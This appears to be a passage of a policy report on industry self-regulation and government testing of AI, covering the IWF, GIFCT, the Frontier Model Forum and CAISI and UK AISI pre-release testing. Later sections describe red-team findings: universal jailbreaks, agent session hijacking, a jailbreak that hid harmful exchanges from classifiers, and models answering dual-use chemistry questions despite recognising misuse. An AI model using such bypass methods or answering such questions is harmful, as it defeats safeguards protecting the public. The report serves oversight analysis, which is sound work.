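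The IWF estimates that British servers hosted 18% of the world's known child abuse imagery in 1996. *Fight against online child sexual abuse content being won* (2018), the IWF's summary of a briefing by the think tank Demos, reports that the share had fallen below 0.1% by 2018 and credits the IWF's model of self-regulation.

The IWF's *UK hosted child sexual abuse imagery* gives a slightly higher share for 2024, when 987 of 291,273 confirmed reports, or 0.34%, concerned material hosted in the UK. The number more than tripled from 287 in 2023, mostly because of one website. The foundation says that website's pages were offline within 24 hours of assessment. It sent 146 notices in total, because a single notice can cover several pages on the same host.

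The British share could have fallen without any material disappearing. If the number of British pages had stayed the same while the IWF found ten times as many abroad, the share would have dropped from 18% to about 2%. A drop to 0.1% would have required roughly 220 times as many pages abroad. The IWF's totals have grown a lot. It confirmed 68,092 reports in 2015, up 118% in a year, after the prime minister allowed its analysts to search for material themselves instead of waiting for complaints. By 2025 the total was 311,610.

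The speed of removal is therefore better evidence that the scheme works, and it is consistent with the low British count. The scheme has achieved much less outside Britain. According to the IWF's own account of the Demos briefing, the global problem was as big as ever, and most of the material the IWF identified was on servers elsewhere in Europe. The scheme seems to have made Britain a poor place to host such imagery, but offenders could move it abroad.

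Even so, few voluntary schemes have come this close to full compliance within their own territory. The narrow target helped a great deal. Child abuse imagery is illegal whatever the context, so companies and analysts rarely have to argue about whether to remove a page, and no reputable company makes money from hosting it. The UK Council for Internet Safety, by contrast, had to deal with everything from bullying to terrorist material, and its members could reasonably disagree about much of it.

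The IWF is a form of self-regulation, but the criminal law has always backed its takedown notices. A hosting company can usually defend itself by saying that it did not know what a customer had stored on its servers. Once it receives a notice, it loses that defence and risks prosecution if it leaves the material online. In the terms of the earlier example, refusal brings a large penalty and the IWF can easily detect it, while removing a page takes little effort.

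Ofcom now relies on the Internet Watch Foundation's (IWF) knowledge to enforce the Online Safety Act, and the two have signed an agreement to work together. The IWF is the only organisation outside law enforcement with access to the government's database of child abuse images.

### Testing AI models for abuse imagery

The notice system cannot solve the problem of AI-generated abuse images, because a person can generate new images faster than a hotline can find them. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, and the percentage increase it gives implies a 2024 total of 13. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the foundation assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in the whole of 2025. Wider searching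 may explain some of this growth.

Ideally, a developer would check before release whether a model can produce such images, but making or possessing one is a crime in Britain, and the law has no general exception for safety research. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for this ability. A company could promise to test its models for dangerous behaviour, as the signatories of the White House pledge did, and still be unable to run this test lawfully in Britain.

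In November 2025 the government proposed a defence for authorised testers, who could include AI developers and child protection organisations such as the IWF. Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) has allowed the Secretary of State to create the defence through regulations, and to authorise people to investigate whether a technology was made to produce illegal material or could be used to do so. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, make it an offence to break them, and charge fees. The tests could cover child abuse imagery, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

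The Act does not itself authorise anyone. Both Houses of Parliament must first approve the regulations, and none appear to have been made by late 2026. The IWF is a likely tester, but its role is not confirmed. The government has promised that a group of experts in AI and child safety will design safeguards, for example against leaks of illegal images during a test.

A separate section of the Act makes it a crime to adapt, possess or supply an AI model for creating child abuse imagery, with a maximum sentence of five years. The section had not come into force by August 2026, although some press reports describe it as current law. The offence is aimed at people who modify models for this purpose, and the government says it will not criminalise ordinary AI developers.

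Testing would remain optional for developers. The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing* (2025) reports that the NSPCC argued it should be compulsory. This is a good objection, since the developers who volunteer will probably be those who already take the problem seriously. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a minister in the House of Lords defending the measure as a way for companies to find weaknesses and "design out harmful outputs". Removing a legal obstacle helps, and only the state can do it, but it gives a reluctant company no new reason to test.

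The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) lets UK ministers extend the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to AI services, which Ofcom could then penalise for breaches. Ministers must report to Parliament on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they have put forward draft regulations by then. The Internet Watch Foundation, often cited as a model of self-regulation, has called for binding legislation on AI.

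### Councils and consortia for AI

The closest American counterpart to Britain's council was the AI Safety and Security Board, which the Department of Homeland Security announced in April 2024. Its task was to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. The homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, chaired it. The 22 founding members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, along with the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, the governor of Maryland, civil rights leaders and academics. Mayorkas deliberately left out social media companies, so Meta had no seat.

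The board's one substantial product was a framework of voluntary recommendations, released in November 2024. It divided responsibility for AI in infrastructure among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and the public sector. For instance, the board recommended that developers evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and that operators be open about how they used AI.

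Two months later President Trump revoked the executive order behind the board, and Homeland Security ended the memberships of its advisory committees. The board had lasted nine months. No company practice can be confidently traced to it. Its developer members had already promised to test their models under the 2023 pledge, and nobody was left to ask the infrastructure operators what they had done. UKCCIS, by comparison, survived a change of governing party in 2010 and had years to revise its advice.

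The consortium around the US AI Safety Institute was much larger, with more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups when the Commerce Department launched it in February 2024 and nearly 300 later. Members signed a research agreement with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards body, and joined working groups on subjects such as testing and the labelling of AI-generated content. They contributed expertise to government guidance that they were not required to follow.

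We can learn little about any one company from its membership in so large a group. NIST published several guides on AI risk during this period, but it is hard to tell what the members added to them, or whether any member then changed how it built a model. The consortium's aims also changed with the government. In March 2025 Wired reported that a new version of the members' agreement had dropped its references to AI safety and included a request for work on reducing "ideological bias". The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

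Singapore's AI Verify Foundation gives its members software for testing AI systems. The country's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, released the AI Verify toolkit in 2022. It set up the foundation the following year to develop the toolkit as an open-source project, with Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce and the Singaporean company Aicadium as its leading corporate members. The original toolkit combines technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability with a checklist of a company's own procedures. Project Moonshot, which the foundation added in 2024, tests applications built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

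In 2025 the foundation ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. This is the most direct link between an AI council and company practice, because the council arranged tests of specific systems at specific organisations. However, the participants were volunteers, and some would no doubt have tested their systems anyway. The pilot also examined finished applications, such as tools for summarising documents, rather than the frontier models they were built on.

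AI Verify sets no pass mark, and the regulator warns that a tested system may still be unsafe or biased. A company can run the software on its own computers and keep a bad result private. Anyone can download the tools for free, so access to them gives companies no incentive to join a club. The tools lower the cost of testing, which may matter more to a bank or a hospital than to a frontier developer with its own testing team.

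## Industry forums against terrorist content and on frontier AI

An industry forum can give its members information that competitors would not publish. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) has worked this way since 2017, and the Frontier Model Forum has applied a similar idea to AI since 2023. Companies founded both forums, and they fund and control them.

### GIFCT's founding and membership

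Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in June 2017, when Islamic State was using their services to recruit. They acted under pressure from the US and European governments, according to Israel Hayom's *Tech online anti-terror group issues concern over Hamas content* (2024). That same month, the leaders of Britain and France had raised the possibility of making companies legally liable for failing to remove terrorist material. The EU still passed a regulation, which since June 2022 has required platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order.

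GIFCT began as a loose arrangement between the four companies. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said it removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first 24 hours and stopped 1.2 million of them during upload, so about 300,000 got past its filters. The founders then turned GIFCT into an independent non-profit, which has operated since 2020.

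GIFCT's *Membership* lists six conditions for joining. A company must publicly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity, let users report content and appeal decisions, publish regular transparency reports and commit to the UN's principles on business and human rights. It must also show an interest in technical tools and support civil society groups that challenge extremism.

These conditions have changed some companies' practices. In its annual report for 2024, GIFCT (2025) says that four platforms working towards membership published their first transparency report, two improved their rules against terrorism and four made a public human rights commitment. The numbers are small and come from GIFCT itself, but they are better evidence of an effect than a membership list.

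GIFCT grew from four member companies to 33 by the end of 2024. A record seven joined in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026). TikTok had taken part in GIFCT's working groups before becoming a member.

GIFCT has a modest budget. Its members contributed $3.2 million in 2024, slightly less than it spent. Companies in the top tier paid more than $750,000 each, so there were at most four of them. Other members could choose whether to contribute, but GIFCT now charges all members annual dues. It spent only about $184,000 on incident response and its shared database, though some of the staff costs for this work may be counted under "member support", which cost $1.1 million.

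### Who controls GIFCT

Meta, Microsoft and YouTube hold permanent seats on the operating board. The members elect up to two more companies each year, and GIFCT's *Governance* names Discord and Twitch for 2026.

The fourth founder, Twitter, reduced its content moderation after Elon Musk bought it and renamed it X. Khaleej Times, citing the Sunday Times, reported that GIFCT members were worried about Hamas material on X and thought its board seat undermined the group's credibility. By the time of the annual report for 2024, X had lost or given up the seat, but GIFCT still listed it among the companies using or connecting to the database. The membership conditions mostly concern whether a company has certain policies and procedures, and a company can keep a published rule against terrorism while cutting the staff who enforce it.

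Governments sit on a separate advisory committee. GIFCT's *IAC Terms of Reference* (2026) provides for six to eight government representatives, two or three from international bodies, and 12 to 15 from civil society and universities. At least 60% of members must come from outside government. Only governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that promises to protect rights online, may take part. Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Australia and New Zealand currently take part. An older list in GIFCT's *Who We Are* also included the United States, Britain and Japan.

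The committee's chair can't be an official or a company representative, and attends operating board meetings without a vote. The board must respond formally to the committee's recommendations but need not follow them. GIFCT pays the chair and endorses new appointments, which limits the committee's independence somewhat. In October 2025, GIFCT advertised for new advisers whose duties would include evaluating whether members kept their commitments (GIFCT, 2025). The January 2026 terms do not include that duty.

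### How hash sharing works

GIFCT's main tool is a database of "hashes", or digital fingerprints of known terrorist material. It works in five steps.

1. A member finds an image, video or document that fits GIFCT's inclusion criteria. Software turns the file into a hash, a string of numbers from which nobody can easily rebuild the original.
2. The member adds the hash to the database with labels for the type of content, any terrorist group behind it and the behaviour it involves, such as recruitment. It does not share the file itself or any data about users.
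3. Other members compute hashes of material on their own services and check them against the database.
4. When two hashes match, the company decides under its own rules whether to remove the material, restrict it or leave it alone.
5. Members can record whether they agree with a label and whether the material belongs in the database.

GIFCT supports two kinds of hash. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash also identifies altered copies. PDQ, one such method, reduces an image to 256 ones and zeros. If someone darkens a photograph slightly, the new hash might differ from the old one in 10 positions. Software that uses a common cut-off of 31 differing positions would still treat the two as a match.

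A higher cut-off catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* explains that the method compares how images look, not what they show, so similar pictures of different things can match. Even a correct match does not reveal why someone posted the image; a news report, for example, may contain the same footage as a propaganda video.

At first the database covered only images and videos from groups on a UN sanctions list, namely al-Qaeda, Islamic State and their associates. GIFCT added attackers' own footage in 2019 and later their manifestos. By the end of 2024 the database held about 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, up from 370,000 items in 2022. There are many more hashes than items because one item can have many near-identical versions. About 76% of the behavioural labels were for glorifying terrorist acts, and only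 2% were for imminent, credible threats.

Not all GIFCT members use its database. GIFCT names 24 companies and services that were connected or connecting to the database at the end of 2024, and several of those belong to the same owner.

### The incident protocol in Buffalo

Hash sharing is most urgent just after an attack, when people are copying new footage that is not yet in any database. On 14 May 2022 a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and streamed the attack on Twitch. The company said it cut the stream within two minutes of the first violence, but viewers had already made copies.

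The shooting began at 2:30 pm, according to *Agnostic About Extremism*, a report by the Anti-Defamation League, a US civil rights group. GIFCT activated its Content Incident Protocol at 4:52 pm, nearly two and a half hours later, although its members were already exchanging information. The protocol applied because the attacker had filmed an attempt to murder people and the video had appeared on members' platforms. GIFCT alerted every member, opened the database to hashes of the footage, and informed the US government and its advisory committee (GIFCT, 2022). Members had added about 740 distinct images and 130 distinct videos by the time the protocol ended the following evening.

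GIFCT's debrief, *Incident Response* (2022), interprets these 870 items as a sign that people were deliberately altering the footage to avoid detection, but acknowledges that the figure does not show how many people saw the video. ADL researchers could still easily find the footage five days after the attack, even though Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube all belonged to GIFCT.

Much of the problem lay outside GIFCT's membership. Tech Policy Press' *Buffalo shooting demonstrates the limitations of existing content moderation protocols* describes how Facebook users posted links to a copy of the video on Streamable, a much smaller video site, where it received millions of views. GIFCT had announced a year earlier that it would add hashes of web links, which might have helped, but the system was not ready. Streamable joined GIFCT in 2024. The protocol probably sped up removal on the large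 platforms, but nobody has measured how far the video would have spread without it.

GIFCT replaced its incident categories in September 2025. A Perpetrator Content Incident now covers footage or other material made by an attacker, and it requires a decision by the operating board. A Digital Footprint Incident covers attackers with a significant online presence who produced no such material, and an Incident Advisory covers unclear situations. GIFCT's annual report for 2024 lists seven activations that year, and its *Incident Response Activity* lists 14 in 2025 and 21 in 2026 up to 2 October. The new categories are broader, which may explain some of the growth, but activations for attackers' own material also rose, from four in 2024 to seven in the first nine months of 2026.

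### The Christchurch Call

In May 2019, in response to the Christchurch attack, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, a pledge in which both governments and companies make commitments. Governments promised to enforce their laws and address the causes of extremism. Companies promised to prevent uploads, report openly and review how their algorithms might lead users to extremist material. Both promised to respect human rights and a free, open internet. The first supporters included 17 countries, the European Commission and several large technology companies. The United States initially declined to join, citing free speech, but joined in 2021.

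New Zealand and France reviewed the Call in 2021, relying largely on supporters' reports about themselves. The clearest progress was in crisis response and in GIFCT's conversion into an independent body. Supporters had done much less to understand the effects of algorithms, and the Call's leaders made this a priority for later work. This difference is unsurprising, because companies all want murder videos removed from their services, while research into recommendation systems may expose something they profit from.

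The Call carries no penalty for governments or companies that break their promises. But it helped create an organisation with staff and a working protocol, which is more than most pledges have done. In 2024 the Call moved out of government and became an independent foundation.

### The "content cartel" objection

Legal scholar Evelyn Douek made the best-known case against this kind of cooperation in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020). She uses "content cartels" to mean arrangements in which platforms work together to remove content or users without adequate outside oversight. When each company decides alone, material that one removes by mistake stays available elsewhere, and people can compare the companies' rules. A shared database weakens both protections. If one company wrongly labels a video as terrorist propaganda, others may delete it too, and the person who posted it may never learn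 that the label came from a competitor.

If 1% of the items in GIFCT's database did not belong there, about 4,000 images and videos could disappear from every service that removed matches automatically. Large companies may have staff to review each match, but small ones, which most need shared tools, are more likely to trust the list. Douek accepts that cooperation can help against serious harms, and sees child abuse imagery as an easier case. "Terrorism" is a much more contested label, and GIFCT has no equivalent of the Internet Watch Foundation's analysts.

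GIFCT replies that a match does not automatically trigger removal. Members set their own policies, and the inclusion criteria cover severe material on which they largely agree. The feedback tool is meant to expose mistakes, but only about 2% of hashes had received any feedback by the end of 2024. Nearly all of that feedback was agreement, though members may not have checked a representative sample. The annual report for 2024 also omits how many posts members removed because of a match and how often users successfully appealed, so readers cannot tell from it how far errors spread.

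In a human rights assessment commissioned by GIFCT, the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility found in 2021 that GIFCT's work could protect lives and safety but could also restrict legitimate speech and discriminate against Muslims, because the UN sanctions list concentrates on Islamist groups. The consultancy called for broader criteria, more openness about the database and outside review of its contents.

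GIFCT has followed some of this advice. It added labels based on behaviour, and a US terrorism research centre led GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, which examined the database's accuracy and transparency. But four years after the assessment, GIFCT was still promising to implement its recommendations. Douek's objection therefore remains strong on accountability. There is less evidence on how often the database causes wrongful removals, partly because outsiders cannot inspect it.

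### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after making their pledge at the White House. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. A member must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to their safety and take part in the Forum's joint work. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms all others that have been widely available for at least a year. This rule keeps the group small and technically expert, and it excludes most companies that build products on frontier models.

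In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's safeguards); threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and worrying capabilities, for example in cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons. The members share this information with each other, not with the public.

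Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, so a warning from one developer can help the others. But each developer has to reproduce the problem and find a fix for its own model, whereas a GIFCT member can match a shared hash against its own system. Details of a jailbreak are also more dangerous than hashes if they leak, so the Forum has a better reason for secrecy than GIFCT does. That secrecy means outsiders cannot tell how often members share information or whether they act on it. The Forum does not appear to publish figures comparable to GIFCT's counts of hashes and incidents.

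The Forum also supports outside research through its AI Safety Fund, which started in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the four founders and several philanthropists. The fund pays for work on model evaluation, biosecurity and cybersecurity. An independent institute managed it until the Forum took over in 2025. The money helps researchers who could not otherwise afford this work, but it leaves some of them dependent on the companies whose models they study.

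Most of the Forum's visible output is technical reports on how to carry out a safety framework, including how to choose risk thresholds, test for dangerous capabilities, and use safeguards and third-party assessments. Its members outscored other companies on the 2023 White House commitments. The Forum now has a more demanding job, because the signatories of the White House accord will coordinate through it. Two of those signatories, Nvidia and xAI, neither founded the Forum nor joined it in 2024.

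### The limits set by competition law

Competitors who share safety information must avoid unlawful agreements. US antitrust law generally treats an agreement to fix prices or restrict output as illegal whatever its purpose, while courts weigh the benefits and harms of most other collaborations. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is fairly safe, but discussing future prices or launch dates is risky. An agreement to delay new models could look like a restriction of output.

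A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous construction, but the court rejected the claim that competition itself was a threat to safety. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the court had also held that encouragement from officials does not make an agreement lawful. A White House request to coordinate therefore gives AI developers only limited protection.

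The law leaves room for narrower cooperation. In 2014 the US competition authorities said that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to cause antitrust problems, and Congress temporarily exempted them the following year. Neither measure clearly covers a warning that a model can help design a pathogen. The authorities also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, so companies have had to rely more on their lawyers' reading of court decisions. Cautious lawyers may advise them to share less than the law allows. A company that does not want to slow down could also use competition law as an excuse.

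### Different places for government

| Feature | GIFCT | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Four platforms, 2017 | Four AI developers, 2023 |
| Entry rule | Six conditions on policies and practices | Develops frontier models and shows commitment to safety |
| Control | Three permanent board companies and up to two elected ones | Member companies |
| Governments | Seats on an advisory committee, no board vote | No seat |
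| Civil society | Majority of the advisory committee | Consulted on particular projects |
| Shared information | Hashes, labels and incident alerts | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern |
| Published record | Annual figures on members, hashes, incidents and spending | Mainly technical reports |

In 2020, human rights organisations warned GIFCT that government officials could use their seats on its advisory committee to press for the removal of lawful speech without going through a court. GIFCT's civil society majority reduces that danger but cannot stop officials from pressing its members privately.

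The same worry applies less to the Frontier Model Forum, because a jailbreak report does not normally remove anyone's speech. Officials also have more to offer the Forum, since intelligence agencies know things about weapons and foreign hackers that companies do not. An advisory committee like GIFCT's could let governments and independent experts question the Forum without running it. Members would not have to share sensitive technical details with everyone on the committee.

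### Self-assessment by online platforms

The Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which technology companies launched in 2021, compares how its members manage harmful content and behaviour. Members commit to five general aims, which cover product development, governance, enforcement, improvement and transparency. The partnership lists 35 practices under these aims, and each company rates itself on a five-level scale from improvised to fully developed.

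The partnership's first report, in 2022, combined the self-assessments of ten companies. They considered themselves strongest in basic content moderation, such as having teams to write and enforce rules, and weaker at using outside feedback and supporting independent researchers. The result is believable, partly because companies trying only to look good would not have admitted these weaknesses.

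But the report gave no scores for individual companies. This probably encouraged candour, since no member had to fear press coverage of its own score. It also meant that users and regulators could not identify the weakest company, which therefore faced no public pressure to improve.

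## Government testing of AI models before release

A company that assesses its own safety work may overlook weaknesses or keep quiet about them. A testing agreement brings in government specialists, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

### From Bletchley to the first US agreements

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. The announcement was based on a chair's statement that set no dates and did not say how much access testers would get. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), to do the testing.

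In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given the institute a model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. Two months later Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch.

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release. Together with its British counterpart, the institute tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published a report on each. In the US institute's cybersecurity tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 challenges, compared with 35% for the next best model.

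### What happens in a test

The version of a model that customers will use refuses some requests, which limits what testers can learn about its capabilities. Developers therefore often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers use these versions to find out how the model could help an attacker, and they test the customer version to see how hard its safeguards are to bypass.

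The tests mostly cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and the models' safeguards. One recent test is DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, which the company Scale AI developed with CAISI, the renamed US AI Safety Institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tried it on roughly 30 frontier models, which generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and that the best model reached 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The accuracy scores measure knowledge, so they do not show whether a novice could follow the answers in a laboratory.

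Testers who find no way past a safeguard may not have searched long enough. Suppose one in every 500 attack prompts gets through. A team that tries 300 independent prompts has a 55% chance of missing the weakness, while a team that tries 3,000 has a chance of about 0.25%. Testers therefore need time and staff as much as they need access to the model.

Testers report their findings to the developer, which decides how to respond. Specialists from other parts of the US government can take part in CAISI's evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The public sees only what the government or the developer chooses to release. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI cannot demand a model, fine a developer or order it to delay a launch.

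### CAISI's record

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* cites a New York Times report that all five companies were giving the government early access to their latest models by June, and that Meta was the only holdout. Officials were urging Meta to join.

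CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. The agreements also cover testing after release, and NIST does not say how many of the evaluations took place before release or how often they led a developer to change something.

In one well-documented case from 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

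CAISI has since become weaker and less open. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the division has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports on AI systems had stopped. The administration has renamed the division the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

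### The executive order of June 2026

The White House began planning a wider scheme after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. The model's apparent ability to find security flaws in the world's software so alarmed officials that the treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called an urgent meeting with Wall Street executives (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

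A draft order in May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. President Trump was due to sign the draft on 21 May but cancelled the event, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. It allowed 30 days but was otherwise little changed, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

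The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the text of the order, sets out a process in four steps:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold. A model above it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets the definition. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
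3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If the government got access on 1 March, the partners on 31 March and the public on 30 April, the government would have the model for 60 days before the public did, without exceeding the 30-day window. The window is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the government a single day.

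The threshold depends only on a model's hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at cyberattacks would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance.

A separate part of the order deals with flaws that AI models find in other people's software. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, again on a voluntary basis. The clearinghouse is to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, confirm that reported ones are real and decide which to patch first. Without coordination, several companies might scan the same program and report the same flaw to its maintainers, delaying the patch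 for a more dangerous one.

Officials finished the testing framework by early August but did not publish it. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that a White House official gave no details of how the government would measure models or report the results. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and does not appear to have been released since. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that there was still no public definition of a covered model and no criteria for trusted partners.

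### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The government used a much stronger power ten days after the order. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a select group of companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models. The controls applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling Fable 5 for everyone.

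The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities exposed this way were "relatively simple" and that other models could find them too. It argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to everyone (quoted at length in CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*).

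Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a filter that detects and blocks particular requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. This is a clear case of a company changing a safeguard after an outside finding, but the finding came from another company and the pressure came from export law. The case therefore provides little evidence of what Anthropic would have done if CAISI had reported the same jailbreak under its agreement.

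Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic then promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. The company also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Such a scale might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious a single jailbreak was.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came closer to the process in the order. OpenAI showed the model to the government first and then, on 26 June, released it to about 20 partners that Washington had approved (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). OpenAI limited the release at the administration's request, but called this a short-term step and said such a process should not become "the long-term default". All this happened more than a month before the framework was ready, and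 the government does not appear to have named any model that has gone through the finished version.

### How the British institute compares

UK AISI has no more power over a release than CAISI does, but its budget is about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press. It has also recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of its tests need only the developer's agreement, but testing for child abuse imagery needs special legal permission.

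| | CAISI agreements | June 2026 order | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; safeguards | Cyber capabilities | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; safeguards; loss of control |
| Access | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Before and after release |
| Public record | Reports on some models, until publication stopped in 2026 | Framework unpublished | Reports on named models and on trends |
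| Power to delay release | None | None | None |

The institute's early publications protected companies by not naming their models. In May 2024 it reported that five leading models were all highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but customers could not tell which models these were or avoid the worst of them. It has since published evaluations of named models, including joint reports with its US counterpart.

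The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. The institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, in every system it tested. Its experts needed ten minutes to find one for biological misuse in one model, but more than seven hours in another released six months later. This suggests that some safeguards have become much stronger, though a determined expert could still get around them.

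Anthropic and OpenAI have described changes they made after UK AISI's tests. Anthropic said in 2025 that the British and American testers had found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from its classifiers, and that it restructured its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. OpenAI said that UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on its protections against biological misuse. Some led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in how it trained its classifiers or enforced its policies. The testers had access to internal prototypes and to the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors, which an ordinary attacker would not have.

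The companies wrote these accounts themselves and had an interest in presenting the work as a success. Even so, the accounts describe specific flaws and repairs, and the 2023 White House pledge produced almost nothing comparable.

### Why companies take part

A developer may employ nobody who knows how a particular state builds weapons or attacks networks. Government testers can use classified knowledge of both to test a model without revealing that knowledge. Government testing also lets a developer tell customers that someone outside the company has examined the model. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer values the testing.

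Companies also have less comfortable reasons to cooperate. BGR reports that the industry generally fears a voluntary system will later become mandatory, and early participants may hope to shape the rules or show that a law is unnecessary. TechTarget warns that participation may become an unofficial requirement for businesses with government contracts. After June, every developer also knew that the Commerce Department could take a popular model offline. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the scheme "voluntary in form", a qualification that seems justified given these pressures.

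### Secrecy, leverage and the power to delay

The case for some secrecy is strong. A published test soon ends up in training data, and a detailed report on a model's knowledge of chemical weapons could help someone build one. Neither reason explains why the White House has kept the whole framework secret. For instance, it could publish the rules for choosing trusted partners without revealing any test questions.

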